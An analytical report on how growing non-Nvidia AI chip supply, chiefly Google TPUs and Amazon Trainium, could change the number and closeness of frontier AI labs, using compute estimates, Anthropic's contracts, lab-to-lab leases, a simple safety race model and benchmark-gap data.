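# How alternative chip supply would change the number and closeness of frontier AI competitors

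## What the question is, and the ideas needed to answer it

Companies that develop advanced AI train and run their models on accelerators, chips that do the arithmetic of AI far faster than ordinary processors. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's accelerators, measured by computing power. Google and Amazon now design competing accelerators, and leading developers train models on them. The alternative chip supply consists of all the accelerators that developers can buy or rent, except those Nvidia designed. As that supply grows, it may change how many companies compete to build the most capable AI and how closely matched they are.

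It is hard to say whether alternative chip supply would make AI development safer. More suppliers could give more developers enough computing power to compete near the front, and in many of the mathematical models of such a race, competitors take more risks when the field is closer or more crowded. But more suppliers could also stop any one company from dictating how fast the technology develops. Whether that is good depends on the company. A developer with a long lead can slow down for safety work if it is cautious, or press on unchecked if it is reckless, and close rivals make both harder.

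In this report, a frontier lab is a developer whose best model is at or near the highest capability available. A trailing lab competes with the leader but has less capable models. Compute means the computing capacity a developer can use for research, training and serving models to users.

### Why frontier labs need so many accelerators

Training a model consists mostly of an enormous number of multiplications and additions, which a developer can split among many chips working at the same time. Frontier projects need tens to hundreds of thousands of AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development. Nvidia's H100, its flagship chip of 2022, sold for about $34,000. At leading AI companies that publish a breakdown, chips and the computing time to run them account for 54% to 62% of all spending.

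AI developers have still needed more chips even as chips have improved. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites an estimate that 40% of the growth in training compute came from using more chips, 33% from training for longer and 27% from faster chips.

The main designers of AI accelerators are Nvidia, Google (TPU), Amazon (Trainium), AMD and Huawei. Huawei relies on a separate manufacturing chain because of American export controls, while the others all use the same manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. They also depend on the same three makers of high-bandwidth memory, which is the most expensive component in an accelerator and was perhaps the tightest bottleneck in late 2025. If TSMC and the memory makers are already at full capacity, a new TPU may take the place of an Nvidia chip that they would otherwise have made. Alternative chip supply would then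 change who gets compute, and perhaps what they pay, without adding much to the total.

Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, uses the H100-equivalent as a common unit for comparing different chips. A chip's value in this unit is the number of 8-bit operations it can do per second at its peak, divided by the H100's figure. A TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a lab with one million H100-equivalents could do dozens of training runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023.

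The unit is rough because it comes from chips' nominal specifications. Chips also differ in memory, how quickly they move data and how stable their software is. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where raw arithmetic is usually the limit. A lab that has built its software around Nvidia's chips also has to adapt that software before a TPU performs at its nominal rating.

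### Owning, renting and buying

Few frontier labs own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use their parent companies' chips, which they share with those companies' other businesses. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

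Some of the companies that rent out Nvidia's chips also design alternatives to them. In *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, the investor Tunguz (2026) puts Nvidia's data-center sales in its latest quarter at $107.6 billion, of which $60.1 billion came from cloud giants that are building their own chips.

Companies have only recently begun to buy alternative chips directly. Google first delivered TPU systems to customers' own data centers in the second quarter of 2026, and Tunguz reports that Google's chief financial officer expected most of the revenue from such sales to arrive in 2027. The commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists plans by OpenAI to buy TPUs and by Oracle to rent them out, in addition to Anthropic's very large leases.

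Whether a lab owns or rents its chips matters because it determines who controls the compute. A lab that owns its chips keeps them if its relationship with the supplier breaks down, whereas a lab that rents can lose capacity when a contract ends. Google is in an unusual position because it runs a frontier lab and also supplies that lab's competitors.

Frontier labs also appear to use a minority of the world's compute. A researcher at Epoch AI guessed that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 20 million that chip designers had sold and perhaps 16 million in operation. A lab with enough money can therefore grow by outbidding other users of compute, even if factories produce no more chips than planned.

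### How dominant Nvidia is

Nvidia appears to have lost a third of the market in four years. The shares below up to 2024 come from adding up the quarterly estimates in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The last share is from Epoch AI's November 2026 overview, which still uses the end of 2025 as its reference point.

| Date | Nvidia's share of compute sold since 2022 | Designers in the data |
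|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2022 | 100% | Nvidia only |
| End of 2022 | 95% | Google added in the last quarter |
| End of 2023 | 87% | Nvidia and Google |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 69% | AMD, Amazon and Huawei added from early 2024 |
| End of 2025 | just over 66% | The same five |

Much of this fall is an artifact of which designers the data cover. Google has had TPUs since 2015, so Nvidia's true share in early 2022 was below 100%, but Epoch AI has no estimates of TPU shipments for that period. The steepest drop, from 87% to 69%, coincides with the addition of three more designers to the data. If we count just Nvidia and Google, Nvidia's share falls only from 87% to 84%.

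Quarterly sales are a cleaner measure because they do not depend on what Epoch AI left out in earlier years. The same estimates put Nvidia at 62% of the new compute sold in the first quarter of 2024 and 61% in the third. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a graphic that uses the same unit, gives 65.5% for the last quarter of 2025. These figures show no sign that Nvidia was losing share over the period in which the data cover all five designers.

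The amount of compute from Nvidia's rivals did grow, from about 350,000 H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2024 to more than 1.5 million in the last quarter of 2025. That is probably the more relevant number for a lab looking for capacity, although Huawei's part of it goes to Chinese customers.

TPUs' share of new compute may have risen slightly in 2026. Google's partner Broadcom handles the physical design of TPUs and orders them from TSMC. Josh You reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in its third fiscal quarter, about twice Google's figure for the end of 2025. But the total amount of new compute per quarter is also growing, doubling every nine months according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If 2026 has kept to that trend, TPUs made up roughly a quarter of new compute by the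 middle of the year, up from 22% at the end of 2025. This is a rough extrapolation, and a single strong quarter could be misleading.

### What a race model is

A race model is a mathematical game in which each competitor chooses how much care to take. More care makes a disaster less likely but also lowers the competitor's chance of winning. The modeller works out what each competitor would choose given what the others choose. The solution is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor would gain by changing only its own.

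An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Two equally capable labs can each be careful or hasty. If both make the same choice, each wins 50% of the time; if only one is hasty, it wins 80% of the time. A careful winner avoids disaster 90% of the time, and a hasty winner 70% of the time. Each lab cares only about winning without a disaster.

If both labs are careful, each has a 45% chance of that (0.5 × 0.9). If one turns hasty, its chance rises to 56% (0.8 × 0.7) and its rival's falls to 18% (0.2 × 0.9). The rival would then do better to turn hasty too, which leaves each with 35% (0.5 × 0.7). Both would prefer the original 45%, but two hasty labs are the equilibrium, because a lab that goes back to being careful alone drops to 18%.

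The result depends heavily on the hasty lab's 80% chance of beating a careful one. If that chance were only 60%, a lab that turned hasty against a careful rival would get 42% (0.6 × 0.7), which is worse than the 45% it gets by staying careful, so both labs would stay careful. The lower figure represents a race with less decisiveness, meaning that a small lead does less to raise a competitor's chance of winning. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners improves a lab's chance of winning too little to justify the risk.

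Published models are more complex but have the same tension. *Racing to the precipice* (2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a model in which extra development teams can increase the danger, especially if risk-taking matters more than skill.

All this assumes that safety work slows a lab down, and there are good reasons to think it often does. Rivals keep working while a lab tests a model before release, and safety experiments run on the same accelerators as everything else. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and half for serving users, so any chips it moves to safety tests have to come from one or the other. But the trade-off is not inevitable, because a model that behaves reliably is easier to sell. To the extent that safety work produces such models, a lab has a commercial reason to do it even in a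 tight race.

### Three ways the extra supply could arrive

The effect of more chips depends on who gets them, so a race model has to specify this. Three supply cases cover most of the possibilities: an equal price cut for every lab, extra chips for a trailing lab, and extra chips for a leading lab. The table applies each case to a leading lab with 1.6 million H100-equivalents and a trailing lab with 1 million. These figures are close to Epoch AI's median estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs at the end of 2025. The price cut is 20%, and the extra chips total 400,000 H100-equivalents.

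| Supply case | Leading lab | Trailing lab | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.6 million | 1.0 million | 1.6 |
| Equal price cut | 2.0 million | 1.25 million | 1.6 |
| Extra chips for the trailing lab | 1.6 million | 1.4 million | 1.1 |
| Extra chips for the leading lab | 2.0 million | 1.0 million | 2.0 |

An equal price cut gives both labs a quarter more compute for the same budget. The ratio between their compute stays the same, while the absolute difference grows from 600,000 to 750,000. The cut may have a larger effect at the edge of the field, where it could let a company afford a frontier project for the first time.

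Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200 costs about $6,400 to produce, and in 2024 Nvidia's chief executive gave a price of $30,000 to $40,000, so there is room for competition to lower prices. But the table assumes that the factories can make the extra chips. If they cannot, cheaper chips leave the labs with roughly the compute they already had and more money, which they might spend on safety or on higher bids for the same scarce chips.

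Real deliveries do not always fit clearly into one of the other two cases, even though the cases look like opposites. Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI in compute in 2025. In November 2026, its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as Bogaart and colleagues report. TPUs that Anthropic ordered while it was trailing may start running when it is the leader. Whether a lab leads or trails must therefore be judged as of the date the chips come into use.

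### From chips to safety

Judging how alternative chip supply affects safety starts with knowing who gets the chips and when. Announcements are a poor guide, because chips may arrive at a data center months after the contract is signed and go into use even later.

The next step is to work out how the compute affects the number of serious competitors and the capability gap, which is the distance between two developers' best models in index points or months of progress. Anthropic's rise suggests that the gap can't be inferred from chip counts alone. A newcomer changes the race only if it comes close enough that the others consider it when deciding how careful to be.

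The next step is to use race models to work out how the number of labs and the gaps between them affect safety choices. In the example above, competition led two equal labs to rush. If one of them had been so far ahead that it would win 95% of the time even while careful, being careful would have given it an 86% chance of a safe win, and rushing would have given it at most 70%. A chip delivery that closes such a gap can remove the leader's reason to be careful, while one that widens the gap can create that reason. The same number of TPUs may therefore improve or reduce safety, depending on which lab receives them.

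The leader controls the pace of AI development if it can slow down without being overtaken, or can get rivals to slow down too. A lead of a few months allows a pause of about that length, and extra chips for a trailing lab would shorten both. Getting rivals to slow down depends instead on agreements, governments and possibly who supplies whose chips, and a leader might manage it with hardly any lead.

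## Find out which labs would receive the chips

A new supplier of AI chips would not necessarily add competitors at the frontier. It may sell mainly to labs that already compete there, and it may run one of those labs itself. Working out who would use the new chips requires knowing whether they add to the world's compute or replace Nvidia chips, who has contracted for them, and whether the seller also develops frontier models.

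### Whether the chips add to supply or replace Nvidia's

A lab that receives an extra TPU can gain compute even if shortages of memory and of advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into one unit, mean that the TPU displaces an Nvidia chip. Parekh reports that Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI had committed to spending roughly $600 billion on Nvidia servers through 2030. If OpenAI buys TPUs on top of that, its compute grows, and the buyers who lose out are those who would have bought the Nvidia chips that TSMC lacked the capacity to make. If OpenAI buys TPUs instead of some of the Nvidia servers, its total compute stays about the same, and Nvidia can sell those servers to another customer. Finding out which labs gain therefore requires tracing the chips a lab gives up as well as the ones it buys.

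Anthropic is both adding compute and planning to replace some of what it rents now. Its April 2026 order for TPU capacity comes on top of its arrangement with Amazon, as the trade publication Tom's Hardware noted. In the third quarter of 2026, it used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts, most of it probably Nvidia chips. Anthropic told investors in its IPO prospectus that short-term compute costs "significantly more" than comparable multi-year capacity, and that it plans to substitute cheaper long-term capacity as its own dedicated infrastructure comes online (quoted in the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Amended*, 2026). Much of that infrastructure appears to be leased TPUs.

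This kind of substitution can shift most of the benefit of a new chip supply to a lab that never contracted for it. Suppose a leading lab rents 300,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips from a trailing lab, then receives 400,000 H100-equivalents of new TPUs and ends the rental. The leader has a net gain of 100,000, and the trailing lab gets back 300,000, equal to three quarters of the new supply.

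### Who has contracted for TPUs and Trainium

Google used to offer TPUs to outsiders mainly by renting them through its cloud. In April 2026 it announced that it would also sell complete TPU systems to some customers, according to the journalist 刘 (2026) in *谷歌加速挑战英伟达*. In *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, Google's chief technologist, Vahdat (2026), put the number of TPU customers at nearly 100 in November, including frontier labs, trading firms, retailers and universities.

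That number is a poor measure of competition. A retailer that forecasts sales on TPUs does not compete with OpenAI, and few universities could pay for a frontier training run. A better measure is how many chips each customer gets. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said TPU system sales contributed meaningfully to its cloud growth in the third quarter but gave no figure. Thomas Kurian, who heads Google's cloud business, said in September that its TPU sales were twice the nearest rival cloud company's AI accelerator sales, according to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026). Neither statement identifies the large buyers.

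Anthropic is the best publicly documented of the large buyers because of its prospectus. The table combines figures from three accounts of that document and its first amendment. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) covers Google, Amazon and the later TPU purchases. Parekh covers the Broadcom leases, and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) covers the SpaceX deals, which the table includes for comparison.

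| Supplier | Amount | Period | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | TPUs and possibly others |
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | five-year leases | TPUs |
| Google and other providers | $125–150 billion (estimate) | 2028 to 2031 | TPUs |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Trainium and possibly others |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | Nvidia |

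Between $286 billion and $311 billion of this is for TPUs. If the entire Google contract also went to TPUs, the total would be $408 billion to $433 billion, but Anthropic has not disclosed how much of that contract is for TPUs or how much of its Amazon spending will go to Trainium. According to the newsletter Augment Pulse, the agreement that Anthropic and Amazon signed in April covers Trainium chips and up to five gigawatts of capacity.

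Some of the commitments in these rows are much firmer than others. Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon their minimums even if it doesn't use the capacity, and it can end the contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. The TPU purchases for 2028 to 2031 depend on delivery, pricing and deployment conditions. Anthropic's total purchase and lease obligations came to $900.9 billion in its amendment of 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), and only about half of that is due before the end of 2030. Cape Fear Advisors add that $213.8 billion of the slightly lower total a week earlier was conditional or could be terminated, for instance if a supplier failed to raise the money for its data center.

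Dollar figures also don't convert neatly into chips, since Anthropic's prices are secret. Announced physical quantities give a better sense of scale. In October 2025 Anthropic planned to use up to a million TPUs. In April 2026 it announced several more gigawatts of TPU capacity starting in 2027, which Tom's Hardware put at 3.5 gigawatts. Amazon and Anthropic aimed to bring one gigawatt of Trainium capacity online during 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Their joint campus in Indiana, Project Rainier, held about 500,000 H100-equivalents of Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. All of Anthropic's data centers drew an estimated 1.4 gigawatts at that point, so the new orders would increase its compute several times.

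AMD, a smaller supplier of accelerators, will also provide Anthropic with two gigawatts of its MI450 chips and invest up to $5 billion in the company, according to Forkast.

### What is known about OpenAI and Oracle

OpenAI had not confirmed by 10 November that it would buy TPUs. The Information reported the plan in *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips*, but relied on one unnamed person and could not learn the terms. Parekh wrote that OpenAI "said" it planned to buy them, which goes further than the original report.

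Some independent evidence supports the reported purchase. OpenAI has advertised for an engineer to lead work on making its frontier models run well on TPUs, for both training and serving, which it probably wouldn't do for a few test chips. But OpenAI also rented TPUs through Google's cloud in 2025 and then, after a new deal with Nvidia, said it had no current plans to use them. It is reasonable to treat the purchase as likely, but there is too little evidence to estimate the number of chips.

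On 27 October, Oracle and Google announced that Oracle would rent out TPUs from 2027. Hale (2026), in *The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute*, describes this as the first time TPUs will be available on a rival cloud. The companies did not disclose capacity or prices, according to EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026).

Parekh, citing The Information, reports that Oracle is buying TPUs to rent to large customers it shares with Google, so the purchase may not do much for newcomers. Oracle is one of OpenAI's main cloud partners, and Parekh hints that OpenAI may be one of those customers. If so, the OpenAI and Oracle purchases could include some of the same chips, and adding them together would count those chips twice.

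### Sellers that run labs of their own

Google sells TPUs to Anthropic while Google DeepMind competes with it. Amazon and Microsoft also develop AI models, though Epoch AI could not determine on what scale. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its suppliers might put their own compute needs first, and might learn enough about its business from its orders to compete with it better.

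Google has so far kept most TPUs for itself, according to *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026). Google itself says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and that half includes companies' use of Google's Gemini models, so outside developers must get less than half. An increase in TPU production could therefore benefit Google DeepMind more than any customer.

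Google supplies Anthropic, a rival, partly because it owns some of the company. Zinner reports that under a March 2026 agreement, Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and offered up to $20 billion in further financing. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper in the spring, according to Fortune (2026). In April, Amazon made up to $15 billion more available, in steps that depend on how much compute capacity Amazon and Anthropic bring into use. When Anthropic does well, Google and Amazon receive both its payments and a share of its growth in value.

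Google's and Amazon's investments in Anthropic make them less likely to stop supplying it with chips, and may give both some influence over how fast it can expand. The investments also give the two largest alternative suppliers in the West a financial reason to favor Anthropic over other labs. A smaller developer that asks Google for 100,000 TPUs is competing for them with both Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which Google partly owns.

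### How xAI's chips went to Anthropic

In May 2026 SpaceX rented all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center in Tennessee to Anthropic, which moved a large block of compute from one lab to another without any new chips. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had become part of SpaceX in February. The site held more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Epoch AI counts them as about 300,000 H100-equivalents, nearly half of what xAI probably had at the end of 2025.

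xAI had less use for the site than Anthropic did. Musk explained that xAI had already moved its training to its newer data center, Colossus 2, according to the newsletter aicounsel (2026), in *EVERYTHING IS COMPUTE*. Anthropic, meanwhile, was struggling to keep up with demand for its coding tools. The software developer Willison (2026) wrote at first that xAI was keeping Colossus 2 for its own work, but he added in June that Anthropic had booked capacity there too. Google had also bought capacity from xAI by then, so it was renting compute from one competitor while supplying TPUs to another.

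The lease soon expanded beyond its original terms. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) traces the payments from $1.25 billion a month in June to about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum payments average $16.5 billion a year to Google and $11.0 billion to Amazon, although it could spend more with either. Anthropic's largest single source of new compute in late 2026 therefore seems to be Nvidia chips owned by a competitor, and most of the alternative chips it has ordered have not yet been delivered.

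SpaceX's AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, paid SpaceX about $5.0 billion in that quarter. If that whole payment counts as AI revenue, Anthropic supplied about two thirds of the $7.6 billion.

The lease shows that a trailing lab may prefer to rent its chips to a stronger competitor if that pays better than using them. A trailing lab that received TPUs could do the same, unless its contract with the supplier forbade it. If it did rent them out, the delivery records would give a very misleading picture of the race.

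The lease's long-term effect on xAI is less clear. The money may help pay for the expansion of Colossus 2, which xAI wants to bring to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. xAI could also get the chips back soon, because either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice once their initial periods run out in January and March 2027. Musk said in May that SpaceX had asked for the short term. Cape Fear Advisors expects this to be the first contract that Anthropic drops when cheaper capacity arrives. A large delivery of TPUs to Anthropic could then free much of the leased capacity for xAI or its next tenant, roughly as in the invented example above.

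### Who owns the chips and what they cost to rent

As alternative chip supply has grown, ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the combined share held by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose by eight percentage points in under two years, to 71%. At the end of 2025, Google had about a quarter of the world's AI compute and Meta about a tenth, which leaves roughly 36% for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle combined.

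TPUs and Trainium probably contributed to this trend, because until 2026 Google and Amazon kept nearly all of the chips they designed and rented out access to them, which added to the big five's share. Direct sales could now reduce that share, though sales to Oracle or Meta would not, because both are among the five. The data stop at the end of 2025 and do not capture every owner, so a change of a percentage point or two would mean little.

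Labs can reach the frontier on rented chips, as OpenAI has, but who owns the chips determines whom a new lab has to ask for them. Of the five companies, only Oracle does no substantial model development of its own, and it will get its TPUs from Google.

GPU rental prices rose, which suggests that extra supply was not making compute cheaper for everyone. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the price of an hour on a GPU had risen by about 30% since the start of the year, and thought demand from Anthropic and OpenAI was the most likely cause. Anthropic's remark about the cost of short-term compute suggests that the market was still tight in the third quarter.

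Rents might have risen further without alternative chips, so this does not show that the chips had no effect on prices. Anthropic got multi-year capacity for much less than the price of short-term capacity, which a small developer has to pay if it cannot commit to many years. In 2026, new supply seems to have benefited large customers through long-term contracts, while everyone else faced rising prices.

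### Why new chips tend to go to labs already ahead

Suppliers have to order chips and build data centers well before anyone can use them, so they want a customer who will promise to pay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that his company must arrange computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring in. If it orders too little, it may lose customers to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. EconoTimes reports that he plans around a pessimistic forecast, near the tenth percentile, to limit the risk of ordering too much.

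A lab with large and growing revenue can make such promises more easily. Zinner reports that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026 that spending was 55% of revenue, because revenue had grown faster, to $16.3 billion. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and in April it signed its large expansions with Amazon and Google.

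Even so, Anthropic has needed help with its credit. Investors set up a company to buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. That company carries about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Broadcom earns money from every TPU, so it has a reason to take on this risk for a customer that orders hundreds of thousands of them. It probably wouldn't do the same for a startup with no revenue.

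Some deals tie a lab's financing and compute to its commercial success. Google can postpone part of its financing if Anthropic misses its revenue targets, and Anthropic's access to the 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs depends on its continued commercial performance. A lab with a popular model therefore earns more money and gets more compute to build its next model. Once a lab signs a deal, the capacity it covers is largely unavailable to others, until 2033 in Google's case and 2036 in Amazon's.

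In an illustrative calculation by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute, and their share grows by a third each year. It would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. The share left for everyone else can therefore shrink even if the supply of chips triples every year. The projection would no longer hold if either company's revenue leveled off.

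"Ahead" in this argument means ahead in customers and revenue. Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI when its sales took off, so having the most chips does not by itself put a lab ahead. The process could also protect a lab whose models later fall behind. If Anthropic's models became mediocre in 2028, it would still hold contracts for a lot of compute, though it might struggle to pay for it or choose to rent it out, as xAI did.

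### Evidence that trailing labs also gain

Meta is the clearest exception. Since late 2025 it has signed large cloud deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, which rents out accelerators, and Epoch AI describes it as spending heavily to catch up at the frontier. Parekh counts it among Google's TPU customers. Its advertising business pays for the compute, so Meta does not need a successful AI model first. Few other trailing labs have such a parent company, but Meta's example shows that a lab without leading models can obtain frontier-scale compute.

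The smaller TPU customers matter less today, but one of them might grow. Anthropic told investors that its software for spreading work across several chip types took "years of significant investment". Google hopes to reduce that investment for others with TorchTPU, which lets programs written in the popular framework PyTorch run on TPUs without rewriting. If this works as intended, a small developer could start using TPUs without spending much on software, but it would still need the money for tens of thousands of them to train a frontier model.

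American export controls restrict Chinese labs' access to Nvidia's best chips, so a Huawei accelerator is more likely to add to their compute than to replace something better. It also doesn't take capacity from Nvidia at TSMC. Huawei's chips are therefore almost entirely extra supply for trailing labs. How much they narrow the gap depends on how many go to labs that train large models, and no breakdown by lab is available. TPUs and Trainium, which make up most of the alternative supply discussed here, do little for Chinese labs.

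### Which supply case fits best

The record best fits the scenario in which a leading lab gets extra chips. Anthropic has by far the largest documented commitments to TPUs and Trainium, and it had the highest-scoring model in November 2026. The scenario in which every lab gets the same price cut fits worst, because rental prices rose and the best terms went to customers who could sign long contracts. Meta and the Chinese developers fit the scenario in which a trailing lab gets extra chips, and xAI would too if Anthropic gave back Colossus 1.

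Anthropic made its plan for a million TPUs in October 2025, when it had less compute than OpenAI. Most of the capacity it has ordered since then will start up in 2027 or later. If another lab has overtaken Anthropic by then, these contracts will help Anthropic catch up.

The other large uncertainty is whether OpenAI will buy TPUs in quantity. If it does, the two strongest customers will both have more compute, and the gap between them may hardly change. Both would pull further ahead of labs that can't sign contracts of that size. Alternative chip supply would then keep the leading labs close together while making it harder for others to join them.

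## Convert extra compute into months of lead and new competitors

A shipment of 400,000 H100-equivalents would increase the compute of a lab that has 600,000 by two-thirds, but that of a lab with 1.7 million by only about a quarter. The effect of new chips on the race depends on how much compute each lab already has and how far apart their models are. Given both, a simple formula can convert extra compute into months of lead, though several labs have done much better or worse than you would expect from their compute.

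### How much compute each lab has

Epoch AI has estimated how much compute five frontier labs used for research, training and serving at the end of 2025. It gives each range a 90% chance of containing the true figure. SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI.

| Lab | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
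| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's figure rests on fairly direct evidence. The company disclosed that its data centers drew 1.9 gigawatts, and Epoch AI converted that into chips using the mix of products Nvidia was selling at the time (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). A separate estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million, which is very close.

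The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. Its power figure comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, and OpenAI is not a neutral source on a rival. The memo implies that Anthropic had about 75% as much capacity as OpenAI, but Anthropic's compute bill for 2025 was 42% as large. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it because many of its chips were TPUs and Trainium.

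For Google DeepMind and Meta, the main unknown is how the parent company divides its chips. Epoch AI thinks DeepMind could have had between a third and two thirds of Google's working chips, so DeepMind may have had more compute than OpenAI. SpaceXAI probably ranked fifth in compute.

### How far apart their models are

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models, into a single scale. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, scores 150.

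OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed at the top of this index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Bogaart and colleagues report that no model since then has led for nearly as long. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and the summer of 2026, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Labs probably keep the lead for somewhat longer than individual models do, because a lab's new model sometimes overtakes its own earlier one, as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro did with GPT-5.4 Pro in Epoch AI's data for spring 2026.

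By then, the best widely available models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored within about four points of each other in the same data. The uncertainty range around each score was more than ten points wide.

The field was still close in November 2026. Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing company, publishes a composite score called the Intelligence Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed at about 62, based on the five-point gain over its predecessor that Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports. Google's Gemini 4 Neon was third with 61, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

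Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures their lag as the time since a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's current score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. On the ECI, Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from three months in an earlier version of its analysis.

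Epoch AI found that Chinese models, whether open or closed, trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and late 2025, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Kimi's 93-day gap would be shorter than any of these, but it comes from a different index.

### Why measured gaps can mislead

Some apparent changes in the race only reflect the timing of releases. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) notes that Google had gone seven months without a new closed model larger than its Flash series. Argon then scored 53, level with OpenAI's best model and 12 points above Gemini 3.8 Flash. A measurement taken the day before would have put Google far behind, although its researchers had presumably been making progress all along. Conversely, Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day after that because Moonshot had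 not released anything newer.

Unreleased models are a bigger problem because outsiders can't correct for them. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A leading lab that uses a model internally for three months before releasing it is three months further ahead than it appears from public scores, unless its rivals also hold models back.

The choice of tests matters at least as much. When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several tests in its index in late October, the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model grew from three points to 12. The leader scored 58 on both versions, while Kimi scored 46 on the new one, down from the 55 that Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) had reported a few days earlier. Scores from different versions are therefore not comparable. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 at the start of September in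 Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), 53 at the end of that month and 57 in late October.

Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Even a single set of tests may have no clear leader. When Artificial Analysis launched its new index, six models, including Kimi, each led at least one of the nine tests. On GDPx, a benchmark of economically valuable work, GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first instead of Claude Fable 5.2 (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*).

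Statistical revisions can change the order too. Epoch AI recalculates every ECI score whenever new results come in. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in the December 2025 data, but 0.3 points behind in the data from the following spring.

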